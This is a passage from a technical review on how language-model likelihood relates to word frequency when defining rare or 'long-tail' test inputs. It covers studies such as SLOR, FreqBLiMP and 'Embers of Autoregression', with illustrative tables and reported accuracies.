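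This kind of error does affect measurements of distance. In the fourth column, the gap between the common and the rare sentence is 22, but the true gap is 20. LINK's separation score δ is a difference between average log-likelihoods, so such errors would make a tail look farther away than it is.

Errors in a model's likelihood estimates change the ranking when they differ between sentences. If two sentences are equally rare, the one whose likelihood is underestimated more may fall in the tail while the other stays out. This matters mainly near the cutoff, because a sentence far below it will stay in the tail unless the error is very large.

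When a model overestimates the likelihood of scrambled text, a rare sentence may take that text's place in the tail. This may suit a researcher who wants well-formed test examples, but it does little to keep ordinary typing errors out of the tail. The models' estimates for lightly damaged sentences were about right, so "How many sigers are there?", with its single typo, would still score much lower than "How many singers are there?", even though the intended question is ordinary.

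Misspellings can also distort a count of rare words. Godbole and Jia used a list of English words to remove them before measuring the share of rare words in each split, since "sigers" would otherwise have counted as a very rare word. But they left the misspelt examples in the splits, including the SNLI pair with "crown" for "crowd".

### Improbable, false and impossible sentences

A sentence can be well formed and still describe something that could not happen. Kauf and colleagues tested whether models give such sentences a lower likelihood. They used five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), which has 30 billion parameters. In their main dataset, they made pairs of sentences by swapping two nouns:

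- "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The second sentence is impossible if read literally.
- "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The second is unlikely but possible.

The two sentences in a pair contain the same words, so counting words or entities can't distinguish them, but likelihood usually can. The models gave the plausible sentence the higher score in 93–98% of the pairs with an impossible event and in 74–84% of those with an unlikely one. People's ratings were higher for the plausible sentence in 100% and 95% of these pairs, respectively. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even MPT did not match people.

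A low likelihood can reflect an implausible claim rather than rare words. But likelihood is a poor measure of plausibility when comparing sentences about different things. Kauf and colleagues found that models' scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with human ratings of plausibility for sentences about a person and an object, but only 0.17 for sentences about two people. Surface features of a sentence also affected its score.

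In these pairs, one of the two sentences always describes a fairly typical event. A model could do well by recognising that event, without distinguishing possible events from impossible ones. Michaelov and colleagues separated typicality from possibility by giving five endings to the same sentence, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the...".

| Ending | Possible | Typical | Related to the context |
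|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

They tested up to 35 models, including members of the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, on 154 such pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin. None of the models had received further training after learning to predict text.

The models could mostly tell "doctor" from "stamp", but they did worse when the impossible ending was related to the context, and worse again when the possible ending was unusual. In the hardest comparison, "guest" against "medication", every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. The Mandarin pairs had the same result, and the models tended to assign a higher probability to a student "baffling" a maths problem than to a student hanging one up.

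Michaelov and colleagues tested ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. Accuracy on the "guest" and "medication" pairs never rose above chance, and if anything the larger models got worse as training went on. On the other English comparisons, accuracy generally rose with training, and the largest models finished highest.

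These pairs are few and cover only one kind of impossibility, in which an object does something that only a living being can do. Models were also more likely to choose the sentence with the more common word. Still, the result held for many models in two unrelated languages, so likelihood cannot reliably separate rare but possible events from impossible ones. A long-tail test needs sentences like "The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest", but a model may rank that sentence below the impossible one about the medication.

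No likelihood cutoff would keep the rare sentences and discard the false ones. *In Search of the Long-Tail* reports that, without LINK's critic, 52% of the tail statements were factually correct, and the scores could not be used to identify which ones. The LINK researchers therefore plotted individual rules using only statements that human annotators had approved. Their average δ of 0.48 covers all the statements, but falsehoods probably don't explain much of it, because the head and tail had similar error rates with the critic in place.

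### Whether scoring models agree

If models ranked texts differently, the tail would mean little beyond the model that defined it. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-2 medium with GPT-2 large on SPIDER. The table also includes their change from three folds to five using the same model.

| Change | Correlation of scores | Test examples that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger GPT-2, prompted | 0.99 | 10% |
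| Larger GPT-2, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 16% |
| Five folds instead of three | 0.90 | 20% |

Up to a fifth of the evaluation set changed even though the correlations are high. A correlation describes all the examples, but a small change in score can move an example near the cutoff into or out of the tail. If the scores were normally distributed and the tail was the lowest 26%, as on SPIDER, a correlation of 0.96 would change about 14% of the tail, and one of 0.99 would change about 7%. Godbole and Jia also swapped some examples between the sets to satisfy their rule about atoms, which probably accounts for part of the remaining difference.

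Changing the scoring model also affected the main result. T5-base scored 61.8% on the tail selected with the fine-tuned GPT-2 large, compared with 66.0% on the tail selected with the medium-sized model. The drop from a random split was therefore a third larger with the large model (16.8 points instead of 12.6), though the dataset and the tested model were the same. On the other three versions of the split, the scores differed by about two points. The tail was harder than a random sample each time, so that finding looks solid, but the exact size of the drop depends on the scoring model.

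*In Search of the Long-Tail* claims that all language models approximate one universal distribution of natural language, so one model's tail can stand in for another's. The researchers scored statements from six of their 417 rules with InstructGPT, LLaMA-7B and two sizes of Llama 2. The statements that formed the low-likelihood group under InstructGPT also formed it under the other three models.

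This is reasonable evidence that a clear gap between two groups carries over from one model to another, but weak evidence for a universal distribution. Three of the four models come from one family, and LLaMA-7B had already helped select the statements. The comparison plots whole groups, so individual statements could still have changed places within or even between them. GPT-2's results on SPIDER suggest that some would.

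Agreement between models would not show that they were right either, because models that share an error can agree and still be wrong about what is rare. LeBrun and colleagues trained different kinds of model, and all of them underestimated the probability of rare sentences. The models that Michaelov and colleagues tested all did poorly when an impossible word fitted the context.

### Assistants and closed models

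The scoring models in most of these experiments were trained only to predict text. Developers usually train models further to follow instructions and give answers people like. This should make likelihood a worse guide to rarity, because the model is no longer learning only what people tend to write. In the OLMo 2 experiments by Jang and colleagues, a model's answers matched a requested distribution less well after such training, which also suggests this. Kauf and colleagues left out models with further training, as did Michaelov and colleagues, because they wanted to study what models learn from prediction alone.

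InstructGPT, which supplied the likelihoods for LINK's δ, had this further training. It separated the same groups of statements as LLaMA-7B, which had not been trained this way, so further training evidently does not always change the order of two groups that are far apart. It is less clear whether the order within a group stays the same, and a test that ranks single examples depends on that order.

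To rank inputs by likelihood, researchers also need the model's probability for every input token. A service that returns only answers, or only the probabilities of the tokens it generates, is not enough. *In Search of the Long-Tail* used InstructGPT because it was the most capable model that provided log-likelihoods at the time.

With open models, researchers can compute the scores themselves, and others can repeat the calculation later. Kauf and colleagues excluded closed models such as GPT-3 for transparency. Researchers can also use an open model to select long-tail inputs for testing a closed model, but some of those inputs may be unlikely only under the open model.

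## How closely likelihood follows frequency

A rare word usually lowers the likelihood of the sentence it appears in, so the two definitions often put the same inputs in the tail. But a sentence's likelihood also depends on how well each word fits the words before it.

### Separating frequency from context

Let p(w) be a word's probability on its own, which is roughly its share of all the words in a large corpus. Let p(w | context) be the probability that a model gives the word after the preceding ones. Then

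log p(w | context) = log p(w) + log [p(w | context) / p(w)]

The term log p(w) depends only on the word's frequency. The last term is positive if the context makes the word more probable than usual and negative if it makes the word less probable. Summing these terms over a sentence splits its log-likelihood into a frequency part and a context part.

Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, give the example of "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak". The sentences are about equally acceptable, but the one about the yak is much less probable because "yak" is a rarer word. They wanted to use a model's probabilities to predict how acceptable people would find a sentence, so they needed a score that ignores such differences. Of the scores they computed from whole sentences, the best overall was the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which other researchers had introduced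 for a different task:

SLOR(s) = [log P(s) − log P₁(s)] / |s|

Here P(s) is the sentence's probability under the model, P₁(s) is the product of its words' probabilities without context, and |s| is the number of words. Subtracting removes the frequency part, and dividing by |s| gives the average context part per word. The log-probabilities in this table are invented.

| Sentence | log P(s) | log P₁(s) | Difference | SLOR |
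|---|---|---|---|---|
| I saw a cat | −16 | −26 | 10 | 2.5 |
| I saw a yak | −21 | −31 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Cat a saw I | −34 | −26 | −8 | −2.0 |

In this example, "yak" is about 150 times rarer than "cat", which lowers both log-probabilities by 5 and leaves SLOR unchanged. The scrambled sentence has the same frequency part as "I saw a cat", but its SLOR is much lower because its words do not fit together.

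A tail defined by SLOR would contain odd sentences, but not sentences that merely use rare words. Likelihood Splits and LINK rank by uncorrected log-likelihood, so a sentence can fall in their tails either because it is odd or because it uses rare words.

Lau and colleagues tested the scores on 2,500 English sentences that software had translated into another language and back, which introduced errors. For a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.32 using raw log-likelihood, 0.39 after dividing by length, and 0.53 using SLOR. Removing frequency does not always help. On 133 example sentences written by linguists, SLOR did worse than raw log-likelihood for the same type of network (0.23 against 0.32). *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) also reports that SLOR did not perform well with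 its models.

### How much frequency to remove

SLOR removes the whole frequency part from every model's score. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, tested whether this is the right amount. They used a more flexible score:

[log P(s) − β log P₁(s) + γ] / |s|

The number β sets how much of the frequency part to remove, and γ adjusts the correction for length. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the score is SLOR. The researchers fitted β and γ to people's ratings of 1,450 sentences from a linguistics journal, separately for each of a range of models with up to 30 billion parameters.

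The best β was below 1 for every model and generally lower for larger models. The best γ was always positive, which raises the scores of short sentences more than those of long ones. Dividing by length had therefore scored short sentences too low, as Godbole and Jia also found when they tried perplexity. The new score's correlation with the ratings was up to 0.17 higher than SLOR's. Most of the gain came from γ, and changing β alone made little or no difference.

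A β below 1 is only indirect evidence about how closely likelihood follows frequency, because the researchers fitted β to human ratings. If people rate sentences with rare words slightly lower, the best β will be below 1 even for a model whose likelihoods follow word frequency exactly.

Tjuatja and colleagues also made a more direct test, using about 100 million tokens of text to compare each token's overall frequency with the probability that Pythia models gave it in context. In larger models, a token's probability generally depended less on its overall frequency. The name of a chemical compound, for example, is rare in general but may be easy to predict in a scientific article about it. The larger models were better at using such context, though every model still needed some correction for frequency.

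*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that PenLP, which corrects for length but not for word frequency, was the best score for a later group of models. This fits the finding that SLOR overcorrects, although the two results come from different models and experiments.

Any such correction also needs a source of word frequencies. Pythia's training text is public, so Tjuatja and colleagues could count its tokens. For OPT, a family of models whose training text is not public, they estimated frequencies from 100,000 texts generated by the largest OPT model they tested. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) uses Wikipedia counts for GPT-2 and OPT. The same sentence can have different SLOR values depending on the frequency source.

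### How larger models learn to predict rare words

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data*, compared the probabilities that small and large models gave to words in four collections of English text. Other researchers had recorded how long people took to read each word in these collections. Oh, Yue and Schuler sorted the words into five groups by frequency and found that the gap between the models was widest for the rarest words, which the large models predicted much better.

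Copies saved throughout training show that Pythia models mainly learned to predict frequent words for the first 256 steps, or about 540 million tokens, and then began to improve on rarer ones. Model size made little difference until about step 1,000, but from step 2,000 the larger models predicted words better than the smaller ones, especially rare words.

To find out how the larger models predicted rare words better, Oh and colleagues cut the preceding text to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. All the models then predicted the rarest words less well. The larger models' predictions worsened more, evidently because they had made more use of the earlier text. Oh and colleagues also found that larger models had learned stronger associations between nearby words.

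Rare words slow readers down more than large models' probabilities would predict. Larger models therefore match human reading times less well, even though Tjuatja and colleagues found that they generally match people's acceptability ratings better. Because larger models use context more, a long-tail test set chosen by a small scoring model probably contains more sentences with rare but predictable words than one chosen by a large model.

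### The same grammar with rarer words

In *FreqBLiMP*, Tyrone White and Yuki Arase changed word frequency while keeping the grammar the same. They started from BLiMP, a standard test of 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. Each item is a pair of sentences, one acceptable and one not, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher likelihood.

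White and Arase rebuilt all 67 contrasts with common, rare and very rare words, producing 1,000 pairs for each contrast at each frequency level. They replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives but kept names and words such as "the". They chose the replacements by their frequency on the Zipf scale, where 3 means about one occurrence per million words and each additional point means a tenfold increase.

| Level | Zipf values | Median word, occurrences per million words |
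|---|---|---|
| Common | 3.5–5.5 | 11 |
| Rare | 2.4–3.2 | 0.7 |
| Very rare | 1.2–2.2 | 0.07 |

The seven models tested had about 4 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. None had received further training as an assistant.

The researchers sorted the acceptable sentences into bins by word frequency and averaged the log-likelihood per word in each bin. This average fell steadily as the words became rarer. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical, was between 0.979 and 0.993 for every model. From the most common bin to the rarest, the average fell by 2.58 per word. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a typical eight-word sentence in the rarest bin was nearly a billion times less probable than one in the most common bin.

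These correlations describe the bins, so they do not show that individual sentences have nearly the same order by frequency and by likelihood. Suppose sentences' average log-likelihood per word is normally distributed in each of two bins, with a mean of −6 in one, a mean of −7 in the next, rarer bin, and a standard deviation of 2 in both. The bins have the same order by frequency and by mean likelihood, but a random sentence from the rarer bin will have a higher likelihood than one from the more common bin about 36% of the time.

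The sentences also became stranger as their words became rarer. One sentence with very rare words is "This gamine who had homogenized most zombis has whopped some galangals." White and Arase looked up pairs of related words, such as a verb and its object, in a large corpus of American English. The corpus lacked 17.7% of the pairs from sentences with common words and 86.3% of the pairs from sentences with very rare words. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a rare word occurs with few other words in any corpus. But part of the fall in likelihood probably comes from the odd combinations.

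### Why accuracy hardly changed

Accuracy fell much less than likelihood. The smallest drop from common to very rare words was 0.6 points (from 78.1% to 77.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5), and the largest was 2.6 points (from 78.6% to 76.0% for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4). On average, the acceptable sentence's log-likelihood was 2.70 higher than the unacceptable one's with common words and 2.62 higher with very rare words, because rare words lowered both sentences' log-likelihoods by nearly the same amount.

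Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a sentence's probability depends on how probable its message is and on whether it expresses that message grammatically. Two well-matched sentences have nearly the same message, so their likelihoods should rise and fall together. Tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese supported this prediction.

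If the sentences being compared are poorly matched, a rare word can affect likelihood more than a grammatical error does. For example, a model may give the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" a higher likelihood than the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself", because "he" is far more common than "Cordelia".

The average drop in *FreqBLiMP* is small, but particular contrasts show much larger changes. Besides comparing likelihoods, White and Arase asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "yes". The table gives average accuracies in per cent, with those for common words before the arrow and those for very rare words after it. The yes/no figures leave out the smallest Gemma model, which scored close to chance.

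| What the model must know | Example (acceptable / unacceptable) | By likelihood | By yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a verb has a passive | These enterprisers were lugged / lolled by the gasman. | 80.4 → 65.8 | 91.4 → 76.2 |
| Which noun "herself" can refer to | Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself. / A bhikkhuni imagines every songster edifies herself. | 66.4 → 55.6 | 90.5 → 72.6 |
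| Whether a noun goes with "himself" | Every opa isn't slicing himself / itself. | 97.4 → 90.1 | 97.9 → 89.4 |
| Whether a verb can drop its object | Shysters thieve / chasten. | 67.3 → 64.6 | 87.0 → 72.6 |
| Whether the verb is singular or plural | A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes / chafe. | 66.3 → 74.7 | 82.3 → 87.3 |

Accuracy fell most when the answer depended on information about a particular word, such as the fact that people can lug something but not loll it, that a bhikkhuni is a Buddhist nun, or that "opa" means a grandfather. For subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the word endings give the answer.

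Rare words made subject-verb agreement easier in some cases. One sentence with common words begins "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has". A model may wrongly choose "have" because "sergeants have" is a familiar sequence, whereas the rare nouns in the other sentences seldom form familiar sequences.

The largest fall by likelihood was 24 points, in a contrast that depends on adjectives such as "tedious". This is weak evidence about rarity because too few adjectives were suitable and most of those used were outside the intended frequency range.

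Some of the rebuilt sentences were hard for people too. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 contrasts. In eight contrasts chosen because the models' performance had declined, the speakers could not decide on 15.6% of pairs with common words and 32.5% of pairs with very rare ones, often because they did not know a word. On the pairs they did decide, their accuracy fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with very rare ones. In three contrasts where the models' performance had been stable, the speakers' accuracy stayed near 98%.

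When White and Arase kept only pairs for which at least two of the three people chose the intended answer, the models' yes/no accuracy on the eight contrasts fell by 4.2 points instead of 6.7. Unclear sentences therefore explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

Splitting rare words into more tokens does not explain the loss either. Sentences with common words averaged 9.7 tokens and those with very rare words averaged 14.0, although both averaged about eight words. When the researchers compared only pairs with similar token counts, the average drop by likelihood was larger, at 2.4 points instead of 1.5.

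Further training as an assistant made likelihood less useful. The assistant version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 averaged 58.9% accuracy when scored by likelihood, but 88.3% when scored by its answers to yes/no questions. The model could evidently distinguish the sentences, but the probability it assigned to a bare sentence no longer reflected that distinction well.

### Web frequency and the probability of entities

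*All Entities are Not Created Equal* (Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues, 2024) compares likelihood with frequency for 3,478 entities. The entities come from a dataset for ultra-fine entity typing, a task in which a model gives an entity a specific label, such as "politician" instead of "person". The paper uses the number of Google search hits to estimate how common each entity is on the web.

To measure an entity's probability, the researchers had a Llama model write ten sentences containing it. They then removed the entity from each sentence, calculated the probability that a model would fill the gap with it, and averaged the ten results. The table shows how these averages correlated with the number of search hits for each entity.

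| Model | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| BART | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Llama | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The high Spearman correlations mean that entities with more search hits usually had higher probabilities. Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was much lower. Search hits are therefore a reasonable guide to which entities get higher probabilities from a model, but not to how much higher those probabilities are.

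This is better evidence about individual items than the correlations in *FreqBLiMP*, because each entity counts separately. But context can make a rare entity easy to predict, and averaging over ten sentences reduces that effect, so the correlation for single sentences would probably be lower. Deshmukh and colleagues also acknowledge that search hits may not match a model's training text and that using Llama both to write the sentences and to score the entities could bias the results.

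Entity typing was usually harder for rare entities. The researchers divided the entities into four groups by number of search hits and measured F1, which combines the share of a system's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds. Llama scored 36.0 on the rarest group and 45.7 on the most common, while another system, LITE, scored 45.2 and 53.8. JoBimText, which relies on a structured inventory of word senses, scored between 19 and 20 on every group, so it was weak on common entities too.

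### Two kinds of disagreement

The frequency part and the context part can have opposite effects on a sentence's likelihood, and the sentence then belongs in the tail under only one of the two definitions. These two sentences both have seven words, and the numbers are invented.

| Sentence | Frequency part | Context part | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The queen washed the bus with milk | −50 | +6 | −44 |
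| The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou | −64 | +44 | −20 |

The sentence about the queen uses common words in an unlikely combination. A count of its words would put it in the head, but its likelihood is low because "bus" is unlikely after "queen washed", and "milk" is unlikely after "bus with". Noam Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is similar. Its individual words are far more common than the combination was when he wrote it in 1957. Hu and colleagues cite it as a sentence that people recognise as grammatical despite its low probability. But linguists have quoted it so often since then that a modern model may predict it easily.

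The sentence about Burkina Faso contains rare names in a predictable order. "Ouagadougou" occurs rarely in English text, so the sentence would be in the tail by frequency. But "Faso" is almost certain after "Burkina", and a model that has learned the fact gives "Ouagadougou" a high probability after "The capital of Burkina Faso is". The sentence could therefore be in the head by likelihood among sentences of the same length.

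A model that has not learned the capital of Burkina Faso would give "Ouagadougou" a lower probability, so the sentence might fall in that model's tail. Larger models predict rare words better from context, so likelihood and frequency probably disagree about such sentences more often as scoring models improve. A better model is less likely to move the sentence about the queen into the head, because even perfect knowledge of English and the world would not make "milk" easy to predict as the thing used to wash a bus.

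## Experiments that make the input rarer

In *FreqBLiMP*, very rare words made sentences far less likely but barely lowered average accuracy on grammar. Other researchers have run similar tests of reasoning, in which a model applies a fixed rule, such as multiplication or alphabetical sorting, to less common material. If accuracy falls, the model may not have learned the rule in a general form. That conclusion requires that only rarity changes, but in most of these experiments something else changed too.

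### Arithmetic with common and uncommon numbers

Multiplication works the same way for every number, so a model that has learned it should do about equally well with 23 and 24. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), using three open models trained on the Pile, a public dataset. They defined rarity by frequency, counting how often each number occurs in the Pile.

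The questions had the form "What is 23 times 18?", with a first number of up to two digits and a second number from 1 to 50. The prompt contained up to 16 solved examples. The researchers averaged a model's accuracy for each first number and then calculated:

performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

GPT-J, the largest model at 6 billion parameters, got 35.9% of the multiplications right with two solved examples in the prompt. The performance gap was 77.6 points, so the model must have been right at least 77.6% of the time with the most common numbers and at most 22.4% with the least common ones. On addition, it got 88.2% right, with a gap of 16.8 points.

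Razeghi and colleagues also counted how often the first number occurs within five words of the correct answer. When they sorted the multiplications by this count, the gap grew to 89.9 points. The count resembles Kandpal and colleagues' count of relevant documents.

Common numbers are also easier to multiply, though. There were only about a hundred first numbers, so the most frequent 10% are about ten numbers, probably including 1, 2 and 10. Anyone would find 10 × 18 easier than 83 × 18. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that they may have missed such confounders. Comparing neighbouring numbers is fairer. GPT-J's accuracy on 23 and 24 differed by more than 20 percentage points, but one pair is little evidence.

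Even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, so the experiment compares common numbers with extremely common ones.

The gap disappeared on one task, converting decades into years, when GPT-J was given eight solved examples. The task only requires adding a zero, and GPT-J got 99.6% right. Frequency may stop mattering once a model has fully learned a rule, but accuracy this high also leaves almost no room for a gap.

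On harder tasks, extra examples mostly helped with common numbers. In one version of addition, the researchers replaced the plus sign with "#", so the model had to work out the operation from the examples. Going from 2 examples to 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy from 7.8% to 26.2%, but it also widened the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers from 18.1 to 38.5 points.

### Rare tasks, rare answers and rare inputs

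A multiplication with an uncommon number often has an uncommon answer as well, so the gap for GPT-J does not show which of the two caused the errors. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, distinguished three probabilities that might affect a model's accuracy:

- **Task probability** is how likely a piece of text is to contain an example of the task.
- **Output probability** is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text.
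- **Input probability** is how likely the text is that the model has to work on.

Several of their tests use a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" People often use a shift of 13 in online forums to hide puzzle hints and spoilers. Explanations of ciphers often mention a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it, but a shift of 2 is rare.

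The table shows some of the results for the 2023 version of GPT-4. The arrow goes from the common or likely version to the rare or unlikely one.

| What varied | Common or likely version | Rare or unlikely version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decode a shift of 3 | Decode a shift of 2 | 76 → 2 |
| Task | Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse order | 80 → 32 |
| Output | Decode an ordinary sentence (shift of 13) | Decode a scrambled one | 51 → 13 |
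| Output | Reverse a list of words into an ordinary sentence | Reverse it into a scrambled one | 97 → 53 |
| Output | Form an acronym that is a common word | Form one that is a rare word | 76 → 67 |
| Input | Encode an ordinary sentence (shift of 13) | Encode a scrambled one | 21 → 11 |
| Input | Give the birthday of an often-mentioned person | Give that of a seldom-mentioned person | 99 → 23 |

The experiments use both definitions of rarity. The researchers estimated the frequency of tasks and people's names by counting them in C4, a corpus of web text. For sentences and the words in acronyms, they used likelihood under GPT-2.

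The cipher results are good evidence for an effect of task frequency. There are 25 possible shifts, and GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences for shifts of 1, 3 and 13 but fewer than 3% for every other shift. A shift of 2 can hardly be harder than a shift of 3. GPT-4's accuracy does not exactly follow the frequency of shifts in C4, where 13 is by far the most common, because it did better on 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the shifts may have different frequencies in GPT-4's training text than in C4.

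Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in C4 as mentions of reverse alphabetical order. Number sorting serves as a control, because mentions of descending order are only about 1.5 times as common as mentions of ascending order. GPT-4's accuracy was nearly the same for both numerical orders (80% and 82%), so sorting backwards is not hard for the model in general.

### What else changed in the unlikely sentences

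To vary the probability of a sentence, McCoy and colleagues started with 100 sentences from an online news service. They made a medium-probability version of each by replacing some words with less likely ones that still fitted the grammar. Each new word had as many letters or tokens as the old one, which keeps length from affecting the comparison. They then shuffled most of the words to make the low-probability version:

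- Are they now building a bridge of their own?
- Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?
- Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?

The third sentence is ungrammatical as well as unlikely, so the fall from 51% to 13% in decoding does not measure how GPT-4 handles rare sentences that a person might write. The second sentence is closer to one a person might write. In the encoding test, GPT-4 scored 21% on the original sentences, 10% on the medium-probability ones and 11% on the shuffled ones, so the whole drop came from changing words rather than breaking the grammar.

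The acronym test had stricter controls. Every input word and every correct answer had seven letters and two tokens, and only the likelihood of the answer changed. With less likely answers, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 9 points and GPT-3.5's by 21 (from 39% to 18%). Output probability therefore still mattered, but for GPT-4 its effect was much smaller than with shuffled sentences.

Common numbers also tend to be small, so the researchers controlled for size in another test. They asked the models to count the letters or words in a list. Some of the correct counts were numbers much more frequent in C4 than their neighbours, such as 30, and the others were those neighbours, such as 29 and 31. The two groups had the same average size, but accuracy was much higher when the correct count was a common number.

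A model can score higher on lists of 30 items than on lists of 29 without counting to 30 more carefully. If it guesses "30" for every list of about that length, it is right only when the list has 30 items. GPT-4 answered "30" for a list of 29 letters.

### Why output probability matters more

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of output probability with Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one with the highest value of

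P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well an answer fits the input, and the second measures how likely the answer is as text, regardless of the input. In a cipher, only one answer fits, so the second factor should make no difference. But if a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, several answers seem to fit to some degree, and the model can output a wrong one because it is more likely as text.

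For example, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence that ended in "a bridge of their owl" and wrote "own" instead of "owl". With invented numbers, the calculation could look like this:

| Last word | Fit to the cipher | Probability as text | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl (correct) | 0.90 | 0.0005 | 0.00045 |
| own | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

"Own" fits the cipher badly but scores 22 times as high as "owl" because it is much more likely in English. If the model knew the cipher perfectly, the fit of "own" would be zero and "owl" would score higher, however unlikely it is in English. McCoy and colleagues use the rule to predict a model's errors and do not claim that the model calculates the two factors separately.

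To test the prediction, the researchers changed one word in each sentence to a similar but implausible one. Both models wrote the plausible word more often than the implausible one, which was correct. For example, GPT-4 decoded "a very beige responsibility" as "a very big responsibility". When GPT-4 could hardly decode a cipher, its answers had little to do with the input. With a shift of 10, it once decoded a sentence about a professor as the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

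Input probability has less influence because the model receives the input rather than generating it. A rare input is a problem mainly when the task requires the model to have learned something about that particular input. Recalling birthdays is the clearest case, since a person's name doesn't reveal the date. The birthday test, which counts names in a corpus, is in effect a closed-book test like those Kandpal and colleagues ran.

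Input probability had no significant effect on how well GPT-4 reversed sentences, translated them into Pig Latin or formed acronyms. It did affect how well GPT-4 encoded text by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model may have memorised the coded forms of common words instead of learning the rule.

They also compared the two effects directly. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, shifting by 13 twice restores the original text, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. With ordinary sentences, GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the output was English and 21% when it was coded text. Reversing a list of words is also its own inverse, and the corresponding figures for that task were 97% and 86%.

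Tokenization may also explain part of the cipher gap. Coded text probably splits into more tokens than English, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake while writing it. This matters less for reversed sentences, which still consist of whole words, and the gap there was smaller.

The distinction between rare inputs and rare outputs also matters for other long-tail tests. A closed-book question about an obscure person often has an obscure answer, so both the input and the output are rare. In LINT, the answer is "yes" or "no" for both head and tail statements, so rare answers cannot explain GPT-4's lower score on the tail statements.

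### Whether a reasoning model still shows the effect

These results come from models that answered without writing out their reasoning first. OpenAI trained a later model, o1, to work through a problem in steps before answering. Users see only the answer and the number of tokens the model used to reach it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on the September 2024 preview version of o1.

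On the shift cipher, the reasoning model o1 had an accuracy of 47% on the least likely outputs and 92% on the most likely ones. GPT-4 was far less accurate on both, at 13% and 51%, but its gap was smaller, at 38 points compared with 45 for o1. On all four tasks with varying output probability, o1 was more accurate on likely outputs than on unlikely ones and tended to use fewer tokens on them.

At first, the effect of task frequency nearly disappeared with o1. It scored 100% on acronyms made from the first letters of words and 99.9% on those made from the second letters, where GPT-4 had scored only 3%. Scores this close to 100% could hide a difference in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder.

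In the harder sorting task, every word began with "i", so the model had to compare later letters. It then did much better sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. In the cipher task, o1 did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the output was a likely sentence. When the output was a less likely sentence, it did better with the common shift of 13.

For acronyms and ciphers, o1 used far more tokens on the rare version of the task than on the common one, even though its accuracy was nearly the same on both. For the other three pairs of tasks, it used about the same number of tokens on both versions.

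McCoy and colleagues suggest that the effect may remain because the model still writes its reasoning one token at a time, which favours likely text. The model may also compare several lines of reasoning and select one whose answer looks more plausible.

The percentages come from a model that newer ones have long surpassed. If a current model solves nearly all of these ciphers, researchers will not be able to tell from its accuracy whether probability still matters, and would again need harder examples or token counts.

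### Several changes in one tail

Li and colleagues also studied step-by-step reasoning in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They made rarer versions of four tasks and measured accuracy when the model wrote out its steps and when it answered directly. The table gives percentage accuracy on the ordinary versions, then on the rarer ones. It has no direct-answer figure for applied maths because the model did too badly.

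| Task | What the rarer versions changed | With steps | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied maths (school word problems) | Longer numbers, decimals or base 2 | 82.0 → 25.6 | – |
| Formula calculation | Longer numbers, decimals or base 2 | 89.8 → 39.3 | 33.3 → 11.3 |
| Counting an item in a list | Less common items or longer lists | 43.1 → 19.2 | 40.5 → 21.4 |
| Capitalising book titles | Capitalise the first letter of the last word | 26.7 → 53.1 | 87.5 → 47.8 |

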